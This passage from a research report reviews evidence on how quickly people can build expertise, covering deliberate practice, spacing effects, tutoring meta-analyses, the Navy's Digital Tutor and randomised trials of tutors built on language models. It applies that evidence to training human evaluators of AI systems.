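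The figures for intellectual work are much lower. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 88 studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014) and found that practice explained about 4% of the variation in performance in education and less than 1% in the professions.

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that Macnamara's team had defined deliberate practice too loosely and counted activities that didn't qualify. Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met stricter criteria. Practice then explained more than half the variation, after a correction for measurement error, according to Ericsson's later summary in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*. His critics still disagree. *Is the Deliberate Practice View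 Defensible?* compares five meta-analyses and concludes that, in most cases, practice explains less than half the variation.

Neither side's percentages measure how long expertise takes to develop. If every surgeon in a sample had trained for 10,000 hours, training would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could operate without it. The low figure for the professions is therefore compatible with expertise requiring long training. It may also be low because little of a working day counts as practice in Ericsson's sense. Professionals often repeat what they can already do and may never find out whether they were right. Evaluators could easily end up in the same position, so hours spent rating AI outputs are probably a poor guide to skill unless they included feedback on specific mistakes.

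### Forgetting and spacing

People also forget what they learn. Skycak recalls that many of his pupils lost most of a new topic within days if they did not practise it again. Learners who reach 80% on a component during a course may not stay at that level, and Beauchesne and colleagues say they did not measure long-term retention.

Spreading practice over time slows forgetting. Cepeda and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after that. For any test date, a longer gap before the review raised scores up to a point and then lowered them. For a test one week after the review, the best gap was 20% to 40% of that week, or about one to three days. For a test a year after the review, it was 5% to 10% of the year, or roughly three to five weeks.

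This sets a minimum calendar time that extra hours of study can't shorten. A trainee can fit all seven attempts at a component into one morning and may score well that afternoon. But if the trainee has to use the component a year from now, at least one of those attempts should come several weeks after the others. The minimum is only rough, because a gap that is too short still leaves some lasting knowledge, and the experiment used simple facts instead of the kind of judgement that evaluators make. Trainees can practise other components while they wait to review one, so a training programme with spaced practice can cover just as much material, but trainees can't learn any of it securely in a week.

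Koedinger and colleagues found that the number of practice opportunities predicted students' accuracy better than the time since they first encountered a component. They tested whether time could substitute for practice, not how best to spread a fixed amount of practice over time, so the result is not evidence against spacing.

### Transfer to unfamiliar problems

The logs are least informative about transfer, the use of a skill on problems unlike those in the lesson. Students have to generalise a little because each new exercise differs somewhat from the last, but the exercises come from the same course, and someone has already worked out which component each one requires. A real evaluator has to notice unprompted that a missing group of patients matters, then combine that observation with several others. A record of separate components cannot show whether a person can do this.

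The 2023 analysis also contains some evidence that practice improves particular skills rather than one general skill. When the researchers fitted the model with less accurate lists of components, the estimated learning rate fell. Treating a whole course as one broad ability, such as "arithmetic", predicted students' answers worse than a good list of components did. This fits the prediction from cognitive load theory that skill transfers only where the same schemas apply.

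Lack of feedback is another obstacle. Every student in these studies learned immediately whether an answer was right, because the software held the correct answer. A developer can give evaluators the same feedback on problems that experts have already solved, and the practice rates may then apply. Work that no expert can check has no answer key, so practice on it may make evaluators more confident without making them more skilled.

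Finally, the learners in these records were already using software that gave hints, explanations and immediate correction, so their learning rates reflect some of the benefits of a tutor. To find out how much faster people learn with a better tutor, researchers have to teach similar groups in different ways and compare the results.

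## Trials of human and computer tutoring before language models

Education researchers ran hundreds of these comparisons before anyone built a tutor on a language model. Many compared human tutors with ordinary classes, and others tested intelligent tutoring systems, which are computer programs that follow a student's work on a problem and offer help at each step. The best-known result is that tutoring raises scores by two standard deviations, but it comes from two unusual dissertations, and later reviews put the average benefit below one standard deviation.

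### How an intelligent tutoring system works

An intelligent tutoring system needs a model of the task. VanLehn explains in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (2012) that this model lists the steps a student might take on each problem, including mistaken ones. The program checks each step against the list as the student works. Andes, a physics tutor, turns correct steps green and wrong ones red, and lets the student click to ask what is wrong or what to do next.

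The system also needs a learner model, an estimate of which skills the student already has. It updates this estimate after each step and uses it to choose the next problem. A student who keeps making the same mistake gets more practice on the skill involved before moving on.

A tutor for evaluators could turn the blood-pressure trial into a problem with four steps: count the patients at the start, count those in the analysis, find out why the rest are missing, and say which way their absence distorts the result. The task model would also need to include likely mistakes, such as the belief that random assignment makes later dropouts harmless. An evaluator who made this mistake would get a hint about it immediately.

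Older teaching programs respond only to the final answer. The student solves the problem on paper, types in the result and learns whether it is right. VanLehn calls these programs answer-based and calls systems like Andes step-based. Some newer systems, called substep-based, can also discuss the reasoning behind a single step.

Experts have to solve every problem before a system of this kind can teach it. In VanLehn's example, a system can help a student write an essay on why the sky is blue, because its developers know what a good answer has to mention. If the essay is about why the blues are popular, the system can help only with the mechanics of writing, because nobody can predict the steps of the argument.

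### Bloom's two standard deviations

Bloom (1984), in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, reported experiments by two of his doctoral students, Anania and Burke. They randomly assigned pupils in grades four, five and eight to learn probability or cartography in one of three ways, over 11 lessons in three weeks. Some pupils had conventional lessons in a class of about 30, where tests were used only for marks. Others were taught by mastery learning, which meant they had the same lessons, usually from the same teacher, but did corrective work after each test and then took a second test. The rest were tutored alone or in groups of two or three, with the same tests and corrective work.

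The average tutored pupil finished about two standard deviations above the average of the conventional class, and above 98% of that class's pupils. About 90% of the tutored pupils reached a level that only the top 20% of the conventional class did.

The experiments combined tutoring with mastery learning, so they did not measure the effect of tutoring alone. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, point out that mastery learning without tutors raised scores by 1.2 SD and adding trained undergraduate tutors contributed the other 0.8. The corrective work also gave some pupils extra teaching time, though Bloom says tutored pupils needed very little corrective work. The trials were also short, covering one new topic in three weeks.

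Part of the benefit probably came from keeping children on task. Bloom reports that pupils spent 65% of lesson time working in conventional classes and more than 90% with a tutor, so tutored pupils worked nearly 40% longer in the same lesson. Paid adult evaluators may already concentrate for most of a session, in which case a tutor could not add as much.

Bloom wanted to find cheaper methods that worked as well as tutoring. One of his students, Leyton, had teachers of second-year algebra and French spend three or four hours reteaching whatever their pupils had missed in the first-year course. On a test after two weeks of new material, these classes scored about 0.7 SD higher than classes that had done a general review. This suggests that a developer should test new evaluators for gaps in basic knowledge and fill those gaps before teaching anything else, although a few school classes are weak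 evidence.

### The interaction plateau

By the 2000s, many researchers believed that answer-based programs raised scores by about 0.3 SD, intelligent tutoring systems by 1 SD and human tutors by 2 SD. This ranking rested on the idea that students learn more when a tutor responds to smaller pieces of their work, which VanLehn (2011) calls the interaction granularity hypothesis in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*. His review of the evidence that year found a different pattern.

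| Tutoring | What the tutor responds to | Average effect against no tutoring (SD) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | The final answer | 0.31 | 165 |
| Step-based | Each step | 0.76 | 28 |
| Substep-based | The reasoning behind a step | 0.40 | 26 |
| Human | Anything the student says or does | 0.79 | 10 |

The benefit rises when tutors respond to steps as well as answers, then levels off as interaction gets finer, a pattern VanLehn named the interaction plateau. The low figure for substep-based systems comes from different studies with different students, so it does not show that finer interaction does harm. In 11 direct comparisons, substep-based systems did 0.16 SD better on average than step-based ones, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. Human tutors did 0.21 SD better than step-based systems, with reliable differences in three of ten comparisons.

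LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* gives the example of three physics students doing homework. One can call a human tutor who sees the student's screen, another uses the computer tutor Andes, and the third uses a website that checks only final answers. If there is a plateau, the first two should learn equally well, and both should learn more than the third.

The plateau matters because much of the hope for tutors built on language models rests on their ability to discuss any part of a problem for as long as the student likes and to work out what each learner misunderstands. Human tutors could already hold such conversations, and step-based systems already modelled the learner in a simple way, yet each produced gains of about 0.8 SD over studying alone.

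One possible explanation is that students who know which step is wrong can usually work out the rest themselves, so further discussion helps them little. If so, an ideal AI tutor would teach only slightly better than a good step-based program. In *When Is Tutorial Dialogue More Effective Than Step-Based Tutoring?*, Chi, Jordan and VanLehn suggest instead that tutors may often make poor choices about what to ask or explain within a step. If they are right, a tutor that chose better could exceed the plateau.

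Experiments in which every student gets much the same explanations suggest that tutoring itself can add only a little. In six reports that Kulik and Fletcher examined, the comparison students read text taken from a tutoring system or watched recordings of other students using it. The average advantage of using the system was only 0.18 SD, compared with about 0.60 SD over conventional teaching. Much of the benefit may therefore come from clear explanations of the right material, which people can get without a tutor.

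Other evidence suggests that the plateau is not perfectly flat and can be exceeded. Kulik and Fletcher cite a review of college studies in which students with computer tutors scored 0.25 SD lower than students with human tutors. They also found two evaluations of a tutoring system for US Navy technicians with effects of 1.97 and 3.18 SD, far larger than any others in their data.

### Why reviews of computer tutors disagree

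Kulik and Fletcher combined 50 evaluations that compared intelligent tutoring systems with conventional teaching in schools, colleges and military training. Students with computer tutors did better in 46 of them, and the median effect was 0.66 SD. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) found almost no benefit in school mathematics, where pupils typically spent about 40% of their lesson time on the software. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found an effect between those two. It included only rigorous studies of American schools, which left 18 randomised experiments with 77 effect sizes, about half of them from a single reading program.

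| Effect in SD | Kulik and Fletcher | Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper | Leite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.66 | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Tests designed for the course or study | 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Standardised tests | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Shorter programmes | 0.64 (up to 7 weeks) | 0.19 to 0.29 (under a school year) | 0.33 (up to 2 weeks) |
| Longer programmes | 0.54 (8 weeks or more) | −0.08 to 0.02 (a school year or more) | 0.11 (over 6 months) |

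The ranges reflect different statistical methods, and several of the smaller groups contain too few studies for a precise estimate. But all three reviews found larger effects on tests designed for the course than on standardised ones.

Something other than the type of test could explain the gap, since the evaluations with standardised tests were also mostly large studies of school mathematics. However, Kulik and Fletcher found the same gap within single studies. In a 1997 evaluation of an early algebra tutor, pupils gained 0.99 SD on tests that matched the program's problems and 0.36 SD on standardised ones.

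A locally made test covers what the tutor taught. A standardised test also covers other material, and often requires students to recognise the right answer instead of working it out. A small gain on a standardised test doesn't prove that students learned little, but it suggests that their new skills were mostly limited to what they had practised. A developer should expect the larger effects measured by local tests only if evaluators will judge work that resembles their training problems.

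Effects also look smaller on later tests. Leite and colleagues found an average effect of 0.46 SD immediately after the teaching and 0.16 SD at the end of the school year. The two figures come from different studies, which may also differ in programme length and type of test, so forgetting is only one possible explanation for the gap. To measure forgetting, researchers would have to test the same students at both times.

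The comparison group also keeps learning. If a tutor gets pupils through the syllabus sooner but the ordinary class catches up by summer, a test at the end of the year will show little difference. Year-long school trials may therefore underestimate how much time a tutor saves.

Leite and colleagues also used a machine-learning model to find which features of a study best predicted its result. The strongest predictor was whether the system provided worked examples, which fits the earlier evidence that novices learn well from them. But the model explained only about a quarter of the variation between results.

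### Smaller effects in larger programmes

Human tutoring also has smaller average effects in larger programmes. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomised trials of human tutoring in schools and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Programmes with fewer than 100 pupils averaged 0.55 SD. In American programmes that used standardised tests, the average was 0.21 SD with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD with 1,000 or more. An effect of 0.16 SD would move a median pupil to about the 56th percentile.

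Some of the largest programmes had even smaller effects. Kraft and colleagues describe one in Nashville that served more than 4,000 pupils and raised reading scores by 0.09 SD, but produced no average gain in mathematics. England's National Tutoring Programme had effects of 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English on pupils in years three to six, and none on those in years 10 and 11. These studies were not randomised, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the trials, but their results continue the same trend.

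Kraft and colleagues consider several explanations for the smaller effects found in large tutoring programmes. Large programmes tended to put more pupils with each tutor and give them fewer hours, and recent ones struggled with attendance and staffing. Large programmes may also have reached more pupils who needed less help. Effect sizes could also exaggerate the benefits of small programmes, which often choose pupils of similar ability. Those pupils' scores are close together, so the same gain in points counts as a larger effect. Researchers may also be less likely to publish small trials that find no effect, though the evidence for this was mixed.

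An evaluator programme might avoid some of these problems, because a developer can pay people to attend and software can give the thousandth trainee the same lesson as the first. But any bias in the published results of small trials would also make forecasts for evaluators too high. Kulik and Fletcher found a similar decline for computer tutors, from 0.78 SD in studies with up to 80 participants to 0.30 SD in those with more than 250.

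### From school pupils to evaluators

Adults seem to benefit from computer tutoring at least as much as children. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.75 SD in colleges and other adult training, against 0.44 SD in schools, but the difference disappeared when they compared studies that used the same type of test.

Some of the college studies taught skills that evaluators need. A program called Research Methods Tutor raised scores by 0.60 SD at one Chicago university and by 1.21 SD at another, where students used it for two to four hours. An hour with a tutor for the logic problems in the American law school admission test raised scores by 0.78 SD among 30 students. All three studies used locally made tests. The results show that people can learn a well-defined skill quickly, but not that they could then find the faults in a real research paper.

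We can roughly convert these effects into time saved. Suppose an ordinary 13-week statistics course raises trainees' scores by 2 SD, a figure chosen only for illustration. A tutor with Kulik and Fletcher's median effect would raise them by 2.66 SD in the same hours. If people learn at a steady rate, tutored trainees would reach the ordinary course's final level in about ten weeks. With the 0.13 SD effect found on standardised tests, they would need about 12. The saving would be larger if the ordinary course raised scores by less than 2 SD.

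Almost all of these students were learning settled material. Evaluators of advanced AI systems also need plenty of settled knowledge, including statistics and the basic facts of the field, and the trials are a fair guide to how well tutoring can teach it. They are a much poorer guide to how well tutoring can teach people to judge new work, which has no answer key. A language model could write its own list of correct and mistaken steps, but evaluators would then be learning what counts as an error from the kind of system they are supposed to check.

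## Training programmes that compressed years of experience

The two largest effects in Kulik and Fletcher's review came from the Digital Tutor, a computer course in information technology for new US Navy sailors. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the course to turn recruits with little or no background in the subject into experts within 16 weeks. On most tests, the graduates beat technicians who had done the job for years. If developers could train evaluators this well in any field, slow human learning would be a much smaller obstacle to scalable oversight.

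### What the Digital Tutor achieved

*Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes the main test, which the Institute for Defense Analyses ran in 2012 as an independent evaluator. The test compared 12 graduates of the Digital Tutor with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians who averaged 9.6 years of service and whose commands had picked them as especially capable.

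The most important exercise was troubleshooting, in which teams of three spent two and a half days repairing faults on systems that mirrored those on Navy ships. The evaluators took the faults from a database of about 20,000 reports that ship technicians had sent to experts on shore. The tutored teams solved 104 of the 140 problems they attempted, the technicians 52 of 100, and the classroom graduates 33 of 87. Only the tutored teams attempted any of the five hardest problems, and they solved three. They also left fewer harmful changes in the systems, which matters because technicians' repairs cause about a fifth of the fleet's trouble reports.

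| Test | Tutored, 16 weeks | Classroom, 35 weeks | Technicians, 9.6 years | Tutored against technicians (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting, average points per team | 132.4 | 49.5 | 70.0 | 4.19 |
| Written knowledge, out of about 350 | 271.5 | 164.0 | 132.1 | 3.11 |
| Interview, from 0 to 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 | 1.07 |
| Network design, from 0 to 5 | 3.89 | 1.71 | 2.73 | 0.33 |
| Security, share of available points | 44% | 45% | 69% | −0.97 |

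The tutored graduates did better in network design and worse in the security exercise, where teams had to find and correct weaknesses in a system, but neither difference was statistically significant. Fletcher and Morrison blame the security result on problems in developing that part of the course. The expert who was supposed to teach it left soon after the project began. His replacements knew less about both security and tutoring, and much of the material ended up as lectures.

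This explanation is plausible because an earlier group of sailors, taught by human tutors, also did worse than technicians on security after the same disruption. But security might also depend more on experience than the other subjects do. The test cannot show which explanation is right.

### How the developers built the course

The developers began by observing and interviewing technicians whom colleagues regarded as experts, to find out which problems and insights had made them good at the job. They then looked for people who were expert in one part of the subject and could teach it one-on-one. Candidates auditioned by spending half an hour tutoring someone similar to a new sailor (Fletcher, 2018, *Adapting Learning with Digital Tutoring*). The developers chose 24 of them and recorded their sessions as they taught 15 sailors for 16 weeks.

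The Digital Tutor imitated what these tutors did. It explained an idea, gave the sailor a problem on a real Navy system, and tracked each step. It asked why something had or had not worked, questioned right answers as well as wrong ones, and let sailors find their own careless mistakes. It rarely supplied an answer or a direct hint. When a sailor got stuck, it went back over what the sailor already knew. Everyone spent about a week on each topic, and faster learners got harder problems instead of finishing early.

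People still did some of the teaching. The software called a Navy instructor when it could not resolve a difficulty, and instructors led a two-hour study hall after each day's six hours on the tutor. At five days a week, the course took about 640 hours, 480 of them on the tutor.

Lepper and Newkirk (2017), in *Digital Tutor Veterans Pilot Program*, say the developer, Acuitus, designed the curriculum to teach 500 core ideas, which leaves about an hour on the tutor for each. A core idea is probably broader than a knowledge component, so this figure is not directly comparable with the practice records. But it suggests that the sailors did not need to learn extraordinarily fast. They spent nearly all their time on well-chosen problems with immediate feedback, whereas a technician at sea may spend years repeating familiar repairs.

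### How far to trust the comparison

The effect of 4.19 SD exaggerates how different the groups would look person by person. Each group had only four troubleshooting teams, and the evaluators divided the difference between the groups' average totals by the spread of those totals:

(132.4 − 70.0) ÷ 12.9 = 4.8, or 4.19 after a correction for small samples

Team totals vary little because each combines three people's work on many problems, which evens out luck and individual differences. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012), an earlier report on the same test, instead measured the effect against the spread of scores on single problems. The tutored teams averaged 3.78 points per problem and the technicians 2.00, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the effect was 0.85 SD. Both effect sizes are correct, but the one based on team totals shows how clearly four teams differed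 from four others, and neither describes the spread of skill among individuals.

The closest available figure for individuals comes from a 2010 test of an unfinished version. Sailors who had used it for seven weeks worked alone on 15 problems and beat graduates of a 19-week classroom course by 1.86 standard deviations. That gap is still far above the average effect of computer tutoring.

The technicians scored lower than the tutored teams partly because they worked more slowly. Their average of 2.00 counts each of the 40 or so problems they did not reach as zero. On the problems they attempted, they averaged about 2.8 points. The choice of problems may also have put them at a disadvantage. The database contained faults that ship technicians had been unable to fix, so it left out many that such technicians fix routinely.

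The 12 tutored graduates in the test were not typical of their course. Morrison and Fletcher report that these graduates outscored 26 classmates by 1.73 SD on the knowledge test. The classmates still beat the technicians by 2.00 SD, so selection does not explain the whole advantage in knowledge, but the classmates did not take part in the troubleshooting. The 12 graduates also averaged about the 81st percentile on the military's aptitude test. The technicians had similar scores, which makes the comparison fairer, but less able trainees might gain less.

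The comparison with the classroom course has similar problems. Fletcher says the Navy randomly assigned new sailors to the two courses, but the 12 classroom graduates tested were the first in their class of 30 to pass a certification exam. This selection probably favoured the classroom group, so it is unlikely to explain why that group did worse.

The course and the tests also overlapped. Acuitus supplied some of the knowledge questions, although the Institute and a Navy command checked them all for relevance to the job. The troubleshooting faults came from the fleet, but the tutored sailors had practised on the same kinds of systems. Such overlap is reasonable for a job with known equipment but, as in other tutoring trials, it probably made the gains look larger.

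The technicians were a weaker standard than you would expect from their 9.6 years of experience. They scored lower on the knowledge test than the classroom graduates, though not significantly. Fletcher and Morrison point out that technicians on large ships often specialise and may not receive up-to-date training. The interviews are a better measure of the graduates' absolute level, because a score of 5 meant knowing as much as the senior technicians and engineers who asked the questions. The tutored graduates averaged 2.65, well short of their examiners, though one with no previous experience got a 5 on three of the six topics.

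The test took place within about a month of graduation, so it could not measure how much the sailors would retain. Morrison and Fletcher recommended comparing the groups again after 12 to 18 months.

A later course for military veterans provides some evidence that the skills were useful elsewhere. Fletcher and Morrison report that 97 veterans completed an 18-week version and that, six months later, all but one of those who wanted a job in the field had one. They put the median salary at $73,000, typical of someone with three to five years of experience. But a survey of graduates by Lepper and Newkirk (Newkirk worked for Acuitus) found that starting pay averaged $54,500 and took about three years to reach $73,400. They suggest that employers initially doubted what anyone could learn in six months. There was no comparison group, and Fletcher reports that 44 of the 101 veterans accepted already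 had a bachelor's degree.

The Navy used the tutor in regular training. The Navy News Service reported that 18 students graduated from the first Digital Tutor class at the Navy's school in Pensacola, and Acuitus says the tutor trained 800 sailors over three years. By August 2019, however, the school's new entry course was instructor-led, according to the U.S. Navy's *IT "A" School Graduates 1st Sailors Under Navy's RRL Pillar of Sailor* (2019), so the tutor apparently did not become the standard way to train technicians. Cost may be one reason, since Fletcher and Morrison describe the tutor as expensive to develop and use.

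Even after these deductions, the tutored teams solved twice as many faults as experienced technicians in the same time. This is good evidence that a well-designed course can replace years of ordinary work for learning a particular job, but weaker evidence that anyone can become an expert in 16 weeks.

### Sherlock and IMAT

Two other military programmes produced large gains in even less time by concentrating on one difficult part of a job. Sherlock taught US Air Force technicians to find faults in the equipment used to test electronics from F-15 fighter aircraft. Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* describes a field test in which airmen at two F-15 wings used Sherlock for an average of 20 hours. Fletcher and Morrison cite assessments in which 20 to 25 hours of Sherlock improved performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job.

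The rarity of the faults helps explain this. A technician who meets one such fault every two months would see 24 in four years of work, and a tutor could present that many in a few days. Sherlock's users were apprentices and more experienced technicians who already had much of the knowledge that a diagnosis requires, so the result does not mean that a beginner could learn the whole job in 25 hours.

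Evaluators may be in a similar position if serious errors in AI outputs are rare. An evaluator reviewing ordinary outputs might see only a few a year and miss some of them. A developer could instead collect or plant many examples and give the evaluator immediate feedback on each one.

The Interactive Multi-Sensor Analysis Trainer (IMAT) taught Navy sonar operators. Fletcher and Morrison cite a trial at sea in which two days of training with a laptop version increased the area a submarine could effectively search by a factor of 10.5. The practical gain was very large, but it does not translate into years of experience, because it measures the submarine's search performance rather than how much its operators had learned. If the search area is a circle around the submarine, that increase requires the detection range to grow only about 3.2 times.

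### Short training for single judgements

People can sometimes learn a single judgement in minutes if someone tells them what to look for. The best-known example is deciding whether a day-old chick is male or female, which poultry workers traditionally took years to master. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked an expert with decades of experience which features mattered. They then tested beginners on 18 photographs, told them where to look and what difference in shape to look for, and tested them again on the same photographs. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 84%, similar to how experienced chick sexers did on those photographs.

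The beginners had learned only part of the job. Professionals handle live chicks, find the right structure themselves and judge about 1,000 an hour with more than 98% accuracy. But much of what made the judgement seem difficult disappeared once an expert had put the relevant difference into words.

Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tried a similar approach with artificial images. About five minutes of training on common flaws, such as odd hair or teeth, raised the share of AI-made faces that ordinary participants identified from about 31% to 51%, and the share that people with exceptional face recognition identified from 41% to 64%. These gains are large for five minutes of training, but ordinary participants still missed about half the fakes. The training will also become less useful as image generators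 stop making these flaws.

Evaluators can also learn when to trust a particular AI system. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used software to find groups of cases where people relied on a model too much or too little. The software described each group in words, and people then practised on examples with feedback. This training raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points when they used the model to look for traffic lights in poor-quality road images, but it did not clearly help with multiple-choice questions.

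This training improves assisted performance without teaching people much about the subject. It is useful if a model makes mistakes in patterns that people can recognise. But someone has to know the right answers to find those patterns, and a new version of the model may make different mistakes.

### What the successful programmes have in common

All these programmes taught a task with clear limits. Even the Digital Tutor, the broadest of them, covered a job with known equipment and a curriculum of about 500 ideas. The shorter programmes taught one kind of diagnosis or one visual difference. An evaluator could learn to spot selective dropout in clinical trials in the same way, but judging medical research takes many more skills, some of which nobody has listed.

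The trainers could also check trainees' answers. They could test whether a repaired network worked, and an expert could establish the sex of a chick. These checks showed trainees which of their judgements were wrong, and the programmes' developers which lessons failed. AI developers can also check evaluators' answers by planting known errors in otherwise sound work, but not when the work has no answer key.

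Finally, the trainers had experts to learn from. The Digital Tutor's developers spent about half their funding on finding tutors and running the human-taught course, and the result was weakest in the part where they lost their expert. Developers could observe the many experts in statistics, law and medicine in the same way, but there are no human experts in methods that only an AI system has mastered.

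Preparing such a course can also take much longer than completing it. The human-taught version of the Digital Tutor began in January 2009, and the full computer version reached its main test in March 2012. Three years of preparation may be worthwhile for basic statistics, which changes slowly, but training on the mistakes of a particular AI system could be out of date before the first evaluators finish it, unless developers can build the lessons much faster.

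## Randomised trials of tutors built on language models

A tutor built on a large language model needs much less preparation than the Digital Tutor, because developers don't have to list every step and likely mistake before students can discuss a problem with it. In randomised trials lasting eight weeks to two years, such tutors produced average gains of about 0.06 to 0.3 SD. A few single-lesson experiments produced larger gains, up to about 1 SD, but they tested students on the material immediately after the lesson.

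### Trials lasting weeks or months

The trial most relevant to evaluators took place in university courses on subjects such as statistics, machine learning and forecasting. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, and randomly assigned the classes to start using them either immediately or a term later. The trial involved 7,200 students in 55 classes. Many instructors built coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, or tutors that offered extra practice. The researchers compared how much exam scores in the two groups of classes had changed since earlier years. Students took the exams without AI, usually on paper and under supervision.

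The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of whole classes. In the earlier example of a 13-week statistics course, an extra 0.3 SD would let trainees reach the usual final level in about 11 weeks. But the 95% confidence interval for the student-level estimate runs from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, and the trial was too small to show which tools helped.

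Younger students made a similar gain in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary mathematics classes. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks guiding questions, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs, while teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had ordinary lessons from teachers with the same training. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The Gemini classes finished 0.258 SD ahead, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. This difference includes the effect of reorganising the lessons as well as the effect of the AI tutor.

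Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice site Khan Academy, had a much smaller effect. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly selected grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo for two years, during daily sessions for pupils who were behind in mathematics. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but not answers. On the district's standard test, pupils in the selected grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year on average, and 0.08 SD more in the second year.

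Those averages include pupils who had caught up and left the sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a pupil who attended throughout the second year. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, treats this as the main result in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The estimate is too high if pupils who left kept any of their gains, because the calculation assigns the whole effect to pupils still attending.

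The pupils could have made these gains without the AI tutor. Each hour of practice added about 0.007 SD. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found an average gain of about 0.005 SD per hour, and 0.009 SD in classes that mastered the most skills per hour of practice.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used AI to decide what each student should practise next. They analysed results for 770 students at ten Taipei high schools who spent five months learning to program in Python. Every student had the same lessons and AI chatbot. One group worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other, software estimated each student's skill from their code and chatbot conversations, then chose the difficulty of the next problem.

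The personalised order raised scores on a written exam by 0.15 SD. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Since both groups had the chatbot, the trial does not show how much the chatbot itself helped. Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, but this compares an exam on one short course with estimates of how much pupils' general skills improve in a year. It does not mean that the personalised order saved students half a year of study.

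### Single lessons

The largest effect came from a physics course at Harvard. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues taught 194 undergraduates one topic with an AI tutor designed for the course and another in a class where students solved problems together. The order was random. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test immediately after each lesson, and Kestin's team estimated the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations.

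The class was a demanding comparison, because Li and colleagues cite an average benefit of 0.47 SD from active learning in university science. But the experiment covered only two introductory topics. According to the broadcaster KQED, Kestin thinks the tutor would be most useful for introducing a topic before class, so that teachers could spend class time on harder problems.

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) compared AI tutors with human experts. They tested 2,383 students, mostly aged 18 to 23, on questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test. For an hour, some students worked with one of 13 AI tutors by text, some had a human tutor on a video call, and the rest watched unrelated videos. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains overall. Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched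 videos, or up to two more correct answers out of 27.

This fits the interaction plateau VanLehn found with older computer tutors. Expert tutors clearly preferred some models' lesson plans to others', yet some of the models they ranked low still matched human tutors in raising scores. One of the models that matched them cost about seven cents per session. However, no group spent the hour practising alone, so some or most of the gain may have come from the practice.

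*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15, from five British schools, who were practising mathematics online. Some students got a written hint after a mistake. Others chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's teaching model. Human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted and approved 76% of them with little or no change.

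| Share of students who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over written hints fell from 28 percentage points to 10 when students moved to a new topic. Its advantage over human tutors on that topic was uncertain, with a plausible range of −1.4 to 12.4 points.

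AI may help weaker tutors most. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for human tutors to send during online chats. Among 1,000 elementary pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The difference was up to nine points among pupils with less experienced or lower-rated tutors.

### Why the effects range from under 0.1 to about 1 SD

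The trials differ in what the comparison group did and in how the researchers tested learning.

| Trial | Length | Comparison group | Test | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and Low | Two years | Other help with mathematics, often including software | Standard district test | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |
| Chung and colleagues | Five months | Same AI tutor, fixed order of problems | Course exam | 0.15 |
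| *Teaching with Gemini* | Eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | Curriculum test from an outside organisation | 0.26 |
| Li and colleagues | One term or more | Similar courses without the new tools | Instructors' exams | 0.26 to 0.32 |
| Northcutt and colleagues | One hour | Unrelated videos | New GRE-style questions, immediately | About 0.38 |
| Kestin and colleagues | One lesson | Active-learning class | Test on the lesson, immediately | 0.73 to 1.3 |

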